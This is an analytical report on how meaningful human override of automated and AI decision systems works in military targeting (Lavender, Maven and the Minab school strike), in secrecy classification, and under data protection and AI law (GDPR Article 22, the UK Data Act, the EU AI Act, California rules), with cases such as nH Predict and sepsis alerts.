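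An organisation can also change its rule as conditions change. The best rule for Patriot depended on whether the sky was full of enemy missiles or friendly aircraft, and commanders in 2003 could know roughly which it was long before a particular target appeared. They could have required human approval, backed by better information, when most of the traffic was friendly, and switched to automatic fire for a mass missile attack. Choosing the mode is also a human decision about the software, and people usually have hours to make it.

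ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It recommends that the military certify weapons before awarding contracts, so that design choices come to light while they can still be changed. At that stage, reviewers could have asked why the captain's main screen on an Aegis cruiser couldn't show whether a plane was climbing. But "largely fixed" goes a bit too far, since the Army and Navy developed very different practices with similar machines. Commanders who assign a crew to an automatic weapon still choose its mode, staffing and training, and should answer for those choices.

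## Overrides in military targeting and intelligence work

Armed forces choose many ground targets days or weeks before attacking them, so their staff have far more time to reject a bad target than an air defence crew does. Whether they use that time depends on what information they can see and how many targets they have to review.

### From data to strike

A planned US target usually passes through these stages, and people can stop it at each one:

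1. An analyst records what a place is, for example a naval base. Anyone who notices that the label is out of date can ask for a correction.
2. Planners, increasingly with the help of software, search the records for places that fit the commander's aims and rank them. They can leave a place off the list.
3. Intelligence staff vet the target, which means checking that the information about it is accurate. They can send it back if, say, the satellite images are too old.
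4. Lawyers and planners check that an attack would be lawful and estimate how many civilians it would kill. They can advise against it or suggest a different weapon or time.
5. The commander approves the target, delays it or refuses it.
6. The crew can hold fire if something looks wrong.

The later of the six chances to reject a target often depend on the first label. A commander who sees "naval base" on a screen, for example, has no obvious reason to override it. Suppose four reviewers each catch half of the wrong targets. If they work independently, only one wrong target in 16 gets through. If they all read the same database entry, whatever fools the first reviewer will probably fool the rest, and close to half get through.

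### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. They said staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, after which the army let officers treat the list almost like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

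If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly flagged. Checking that the target is a man catches only the errors where the software picked a woman. It misses policemen, militants' male relatives and men who share a militant's name, all of whom the officers said Lavender sometimes flagged. The 90% figure may also be too high. One source said the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", so a reviewer using the same loose definition could mark a civilian as a correct result.

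The army denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts of the length of the checks could be true, since the army was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. In a 2023 talk, an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known Hamas members, which makes the army's denial harder to accept. He also said that people made the final decisions. No outside body has published an inspection of Lavender, so the 20-second and 90% figures still depend on what Abraham's sources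 told him.

If the figure is right, the short checks were largely a choice. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so a team of 30 could finish them in a day. At five minutes each, the same team would need about 13 working days, a significant but feasible delay in a war. The extra minutes would help only if analysts had separate evidence to check the name against.

### Maven and the school in Minab

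The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and other intelligence, into a single display for planners and commanders. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that the military was using it to generate and rank targets in the war with Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, said that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

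On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of the public information about how this happened comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials, all unnamed. The evidence for some of the claims is much better than for others:

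| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have |
| The site was visibly a school | Commercial satellite images show separating walls by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018 |
| The main targeting database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Unnamed officials |
| Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to that database | Unnamed officials |
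| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| AI decided by itself to attack the school | None of this reporting supports it |

The reports about the images are not entirely consistent. The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school, but an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the image was older than that and the data had not been updated, or it showed the changes and whoever examined it missed them.

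The officials say some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why the staff expected this, and Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error, like those in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. It would also be a failure of management, because somebody should have told the staff what the software didn't check.

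Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools claims they have already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The tools could well prevent a similar strike. But staff will also find it more reassuring when no warning appears, so the military should test whether they now check less for themselves.

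Stale records have caused similar disasters without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. According to the US government, the CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases meant to protect embassies still held the old address. China did not accept this explanation. By the US account, one intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to raise his concerns by phone, but this didn't stop the strike. So a bad label and a rushed process could have produced Minab without Maven, although Maven may have made it more likely by speeding up the targeting process. Zee News reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

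The Pentagon had also removed many of the people most likely to object. Officials said it had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90% and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school, and no rule required one to. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each review took an hour, ten specialists would have needed about two and a half working weeks to review them all, and one specialist would have needed about 25 working weeks.

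### The unreleased investigation

Cooper ordered an investigation in March and told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. Bloomberg's *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the elections. There was no sign of its release by early December.

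The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by saying that the investigation is still open. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. Congress was still negotiating the final bill on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

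Until the report is published, outsiders cannot establish what Maven displayed, who looked at it or how long they had to review it. Those facts matter more for judging the human review than whether the software used AI.

### What the US rules cover

The best-known US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets a person has selected. The directive sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for "appropriate" judgment, partly because a missile defence crew and a planning staff need different amounts of both.

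The bigger gap is that the directive governs only weapon systems. Planning software that suggests a building as a target isn't a weapon, and a Tomahawk sent to a location that a person approved has a human-selected target. The strike could therefore satisfy the directive even if software found the building, ranked it and supplied the evidence, and the person approved it in seconds. The law of war still applies to that person, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test whether the person could have spotted a mistake.

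Guidance for AI more generally is weaker. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, the office that teaches people about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts.

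The Pentagon's targeting doctrine covers how staff choose targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV describes the contents. The doctrine distinguishes today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, from future ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

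They also warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and they hold commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. They acknowledge that AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines but don't provide any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, which is about the future, but it gives little assurance that the arrangement will last.

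One person monitoring every strike at the rate of the first day in Iran would have had about 86 seconds for each. That could be enough time to confirm a target that others had already checked properly, but it isn't enough to discover that a naval base has become a school.

In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not call for the directive to cover decision support. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarized the order on 8 June, so the deadline fell no later than early September. No news report of an update seems to have appeared by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

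Small Wars Journal's summary includes a line making commanders personally accountable for preventing AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance. This line shouldn't be read as a new rule about who answers for a mistaken strike.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Better definitions would help with drones that choose their own targets, but software that only recommends targets would need separate rules.

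### Who answers under the law of war

The law of war places duties on people and states that can't be transferred to software. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. In case of doubt, they must presume that a school is civilian. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States and Israel haven't joined the treaty, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. Under the Pentagon's manual, revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

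What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including how much time there is. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that hurrying to hit pre-planned targets isn't the same as responding to an attack. That seems right, because a government that chooses when to start a war can't easily claim it had no time to look at a recent photograph.

Courts and investigators usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal in Nuremberg applied a version of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary given what he knew. The test for an appropriate override is similar in that a bad outcome doesn't by itself make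 the decision wrong. But a reasonable commander also seeks information that is easy to get. An officer who trusts a tool with a good record after checking its sources has a much stronger case than one who never asked what the tool checks.

Under the treaty of the International Criminal Court, commanders can also be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime. If the officer who approved a strike honestly believed the software's output, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, even if the commander set up a reckless process.

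Intent is the hardest part to prove. The court's treaty makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an officer who sincerely thought a school was a naval base didn't intend to attack a school. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them. The general who announced this said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Some international judgments have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but ordinary carelessness isn't enough.

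Automation bias makes this worse, because the more an officer trusts the output, the easier it is to show that the mistake was honest. But officers who knew Lavender's reported error rate of one name in ten, and who checked only that the target was a man, would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that a particular officer knew the error rate, which is one reason to record what reviewers see about a tool's accuracy.

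Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, in the Minab case, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence", which suggests something closer to recklessness. The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

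A state can be responsible for breaking the law of war even if no prosecutor can prove any individual's intent. The institution can therefore be held to account without making the last officer to click "approve" take the blame for a failure they had little control over. But a state rarely volunteers compensation for a strike it hasn't admitted to.

### The case for the software and the case against

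The military's best argument for AI is that it lets people use more of what they already know. Staff can't read every report about every building, but software can check a target against many sources and flag where they disagree. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review. If the reports about Minab are correct, connecting the analysts' 2019 notes to the main database might have saved the school. Better information can also make more precautions feasible, which would strengthen the legal duty to take them.

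Commanders also fear losing to an enemy who decides faster. Speed can protect their own troops, and sometimes civilians, when a missile launcher is about to fire or move. The argument for speed is weaker when the target is a long-standing building.

Critics reply that armies tend to use the time they save to attack more targets. If software lets an army prepare a target list ten times faster and the number of lawyers and imagery specialists stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the scrutiny unless the commander slows down. The problem was worse at Minab because the Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm staff. Some suppliers have doubts too. Anthropic, whose AI the US used in its Iran operations, fell out with the Pentagon because the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

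Neither side has the numbers to settle the argument, because nobody has published how many lawful targets Maven helped to identify, how many bad ones it helped to remove, or how often staff made similar errors without it. Minab shows that a process using AI can go terribly wrong. Researchers would need the error rate per target with and without AI, and the total number of targets, to know whether AI made such strikes more or less common. The total matters because an army could halve its error rate and still kill more civilians by mistake if it attacked three times as many places.

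The sensible compromise is to use software to speed up the search for targets, and especially for reasons to reject them, but to have people approve only as many as they can properly check. Commanders might not accept such a cap in a major war.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice when judging whether aircraft are friendly or hostile. They recruited 9,000 adults across nine countries (Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States). Participants gave a first answer, saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

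Horowitz and Kahn expected people's knowledge of AI to matter, and it did, but knowing more didn't always help. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected whether people switched their answers.

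The study compared different people and didn't train anyone, and those who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or interest in technology. It therefore doesn't establish that a short introduction to AI could make a sceptical recruit overconfident, though that is a practical worry.

The participants were ordinary members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Officers have more practice and more at stake, but they also have superiors who want a quick answer. The experiment is decent evidence that background knowledge shapes reliance on AI, but much weaker evidence of how often a CENTCOM officer would accept a bad target. A similar test on real targeting teams, with wrong entries hidden in their lists, would cost little compared with one Tomahawk missile.

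### Standards for intelligence analysts

In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets rules for how intelligence analysts explain how much to trust a claim. They must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns probabilities to words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 95% to 99% for "almost certain". Analysts must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, since a forecast of 60% could rest on excellent sources or on one doubtful informant. A companion directive, 206, sets rules for citing sources in finished reports.

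These rules would be a good model for target recommendations. An entry that read "naval facility, 2016 image, no later confirmation" would be more likely to prompt an override than one that read only "naval facility." A score of 87 out of 100 is worse, because it looks precise without showing what evidence went into it or whether it means an 87% chance of being right. If the software can't provide a source and a date, the analyst can't honestly meet the standard by copying its answer into a report.

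CORA's citations seem to have misled some doctors, so citations alone won't solve the problem. In intelligence work, unlike most of medicine, secrecy can also stop a reader from seeing the source at all. An analyst may know only that a "reliable" source reported something, and three reports may come from the same person. Software that counts them as three confirmations would repeat the radiologists' double-counting error on a much larger scale.

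Analysts can object through their managers, and Directive 203 provides an ombudsman for concerns about analytic standards. These channels protect an analyst who refuses to sign a report based on a doubtful AI output. They help much less when the output goes directly into a targeting system without an analyst's signature.

### Software that decides what is secret

People may soon also rely partly on AI to decide whether information should be secret. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can make the initial decision to classify information. They must find that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, they must leave it unclassified.

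Far more people do derivative classification, which means carrying existing markings into new documents. Someone who summarises a secret report marks the summary using the report or an official guide, and does not need original classification authority. One bad original classification decision can therefore spread through thousands of documents.

A person with authorised access who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it, and the order encourages and expects them to. They can first ask the classifier informally. A formal challenge must be in writing to the agency, but it need only question why the information is classified, or why it is classified at that level. An impartial official or panel reviews the challenge, and the agency may not retaliate. The agency should respond in writing within 60 days. If it hasn't responded within 120 days, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security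 Classification Appeals Panel, which also hears appeals against refusals. The challenger must keep protecting the information at its current level throughout. This override right involves a long delay, which is reasonable because disclosure can't be undone.

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of automated classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that a small deployment should begin within six months, using an Air Force system called ACME. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. That could mean a searchable record of what officials decide, or a system that in practice decides for them. These are very different, and the memo's phrase "artificial intelligence-aided tools"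 could describe either.

The current classification process needs help. An Air Force notice describes hundreds of officials working with outdated programs, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Software could apply the same rule to the same fact every time, and correcting one faulty rule could fix thousands of markings at once. But it would also repeat its mistakes. A 1% error rate across the backlog would mean 1.4 million wrongly marked pages, and human reviewers would have no easy way to find them.

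The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. Releasing a real secret can expose a military plan, while marking a harmless page secret keeps it from an ally or the public. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher who spoke to Lawrence, warned that adversaries can piece together something sensitive from several individually harmless releases, which a page-by-page check would miss. Letting the software raise a classification freely but requiring a person to approve lowering it would encourage over-classification, one of the problems the pilot is supposed to fix.

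Someone must also be able to answer a challenge. An official who classified a document can explain what damage they feared, and a colleague can dispute it. If ACME proposes the marking and the official approves hundreds a day, the official may have no reason to give beyond the software's output. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping a named official for each original decision, storing the reason with the marking and tracking how often challenges succeed. It should also have people review a random sample of unchallenged pages, because few holders will spend months contesting one wrongly marked page.

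## What makes the power to override real in law and at work

An official who signs hundreds of proposed secrecy markings a day probably decides very few of them. Data protection law has dealt with this problem for decades, because a ban on decisions by machines is easy to evade if a single click counts as a human decision. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 already barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive generalised the idea in 1995, and it is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

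### Article 22 and the rubber stamp

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly serious decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved.

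An organisation can still leave such a decision to software if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

Most disputes over Article 22 are about the word "solely". The EU's data protection regulators interpreted it in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, quotes them as requiring a reviewer with the "authority and competence to change the decision". Under the guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp the software's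 output.

If a person really decides, Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither do its rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Someone refused a loan after a poor but genuine human review can have fewer rights than someone refused automatically. This gives organisations a good reason to claim that their staff decide everything, so a regulator can't rely on that claim alone.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million under these rules. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber's software had suspended or permanently blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, with no person involved, and that Uber hadn't properly told them so. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers. Uber plans to appeal. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says that it ended the practices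 in 2021 and 2022 and that people now review suspensions. On the regulator's account, nobody approved the decisions, which makes this case much easier to judge than one where somebody clicks "approve" every time.

### When the score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't disclose which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

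If that argument had succeeded, she would have had no one to turn to for an explanation. The lender, which had made the decision, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks rely on scores this heavily, refusing a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. Agencies can still calculate credit scores under one of the exceptions, but the German court doubted that German law provided a valid one.

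In a second case, decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person. Rijo adds that a company claiming trade secrecy must now submit the claim to a regulator or court and can't just refuse to answer.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case could plausibly apply to companies that sell scores for hiring or for detecting benefit fraud, if the people who receive the scores nearly always follow them. But nearly always following a score doesn't prove that nobody checked it. Suppose a score is right 98% of the time. A perfect reviewer would overturn about two results in every 100, and would have a 13% chance of finding nothing to overturn in a given batch of 100. On a small sample, that reviewer can look the same as one who never reads the file and overturns nothing, so a regulator also has to look at how the reviewers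 work.

### The UK's test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

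The main change, in force since 5 February 2026, is to the rules for decisions that fail the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British company may now leave significant decisions to software in most cases, but it must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

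The police are subject to nearly the same test, but can withhold the safeguards when, for example, providing them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The Act is more lenient with the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently escape that label even if the officer who could have rejected the output never looked at it. For everyone else, an unused opportunity isn't enough. The Lavender officers' accounts of 20-second checks suggest that this stricter rule is better.

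The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the ordinary test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
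4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be involved in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because the designers finish their work before anyone applies for a job or loan.

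The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO had indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code should come later, though it isn't expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will then have to take the code into account, which they don't have to do with guidance.

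### Managers who only read the green ones

The ICO also looked at how employers use recruitment software that scores applicants for "fit". Most employers told the ICO that the software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that many were, in practice, making solely automated decisions.

In one case study, a tool rates job candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager has been trained to review everyone but has many applications, so he or she reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated, even though a human clicked the button. So the same manager may be making real decisions about some candidates and only passing on the software's decision about others.

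This pattern is worse than it looks because the manager checks for only one kind of mistake. An interview will probably expose a weak candidate whom the tool rated green, but nobody will discover a strong candidate rated red, because the manager never interviews them. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had the opposite fault of hiring too many people whom the test rated poorly. But that study can't justify ignoring every red candidate, since it doesn't cover a tool that has the wrong data or misreads someone's answers.

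At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 applications would take one manager about 83 hours, or two working weeks. An employer who can't spare the time has a second lawful option, according to the ICO, which is to admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards. This is often more honest. A rejected candidate who knows that software rejected them, and can ask for a person to look again, is better off than one who has supposedly had a human review already.

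### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR's rule depends on how an organisation reaches a decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates the tool. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The maker must build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely.

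The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to Recital 73, this is because a wrong match has serious consequences. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

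The word "separately" matters because, as with military targets, a second check adds little if the second person sees that the first has already confirmed the match, or if both rely on the same blurred photograph. The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies when EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A false match is most likely to end in an arrest or a deportation in those fields, so the rule's protection depends heavily on how often governments use the exception.

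Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the Act, argues that overseers must be able to overrule the system without permission, and that they lack authority if a manager reviews each override as an exception.

An employer has to review overrides to find out whether they are any good, and the evidence on bail judges shows that many aren't. These reviews put pressure on staff to accept the AI's recommendations mainly when nobody reviews the acceptances as well. A manager who examines ten overrides and ten acceptances from each member of staff doesn't signal that either choice is preferred.

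The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate, including many medical devices. Until then, a European worker who wants to override software has to rely mainly on the GDPR, employment law and the rules of their profession.

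### California reserves some decisions to people

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a person to make particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

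The restriction is one-sided, since an insurer can still let software approve a claim. This makes sense for the patient, who is unlikely to complain about a wrong approval. Allegheny County's approval rule for call screeners is similarly one-sided.

SB 1120 is more precise than Article 22 about who must decide and what they must consider. But it sets no minimum time for the review, so a physician who signs denials in batches would appear to comply. A patient would need the insurer's internal records to show that the physician hadn't considered their history.

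In September 2026 California also banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The word "alone" will raise the same problem as "solely", because a manager who signs whatever the software proposes is technically part of the decision. The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decision-making technology, which Rijo reports businesses must follow from January 2027.

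### nH Predict: what is alleged and what courts have decided

An employer can leave staff the right to override while making sure they hardly ever use it. A 2023 lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, of doing this, among other things. The plaintiffs, who include the estate of a patient named Gene Lokken, sued over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

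They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that patients still needed. They also allege that the company told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. If that is true, the staff had no real discretion, because 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to what care a patient may need.

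The complaint's most famous figure is that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. That is not the error rate for all denials, though many people have read it that way. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would have looked again at the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90% and still be alarmingly high.

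The courts haven't decided whether any of this happened. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law preempted them, but let the claims for breach of contract and good faith continue.

On 9 March 2026 the court partly granted their request for documents. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reports that the requests covered UnitedHealth's coverage policies, its use and supervision of nH Predict, and its staff training. This order wasn't a finding against UnitedHealth either, but it matters for overrides because training materials and performance targets might show whether managers punished people for ignoring a tool, which can't be learned from a company's public description of the tool as a guide.

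### Nurses who needed a doctor's permission

Hospitals can produce a similar effect without meaning to. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was confident that the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count just as an infection does. But the hospital's rules let her depart from the sepsis protocol only with a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the patient's blood.

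In 2025, the Associated Press described a more dangerous case. Software flagged a newly arrived patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, realised that the patient was on dialysis and could be harmed by that much fluid. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slow infusion instead, but only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

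Both accounts come from the nurses, and Beebe represented her union at the hospital. Requiring a nurse to get permission before overriding an alert is defensible for Beebe's patient, because sepsis kills quickly and an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm. It's a bad rule for Hart's patient, because obeying a wrong alert could have caused serious injury. A hospital could reasonably require permission to skip a test but let any nurse halt a treatment while someone checks.

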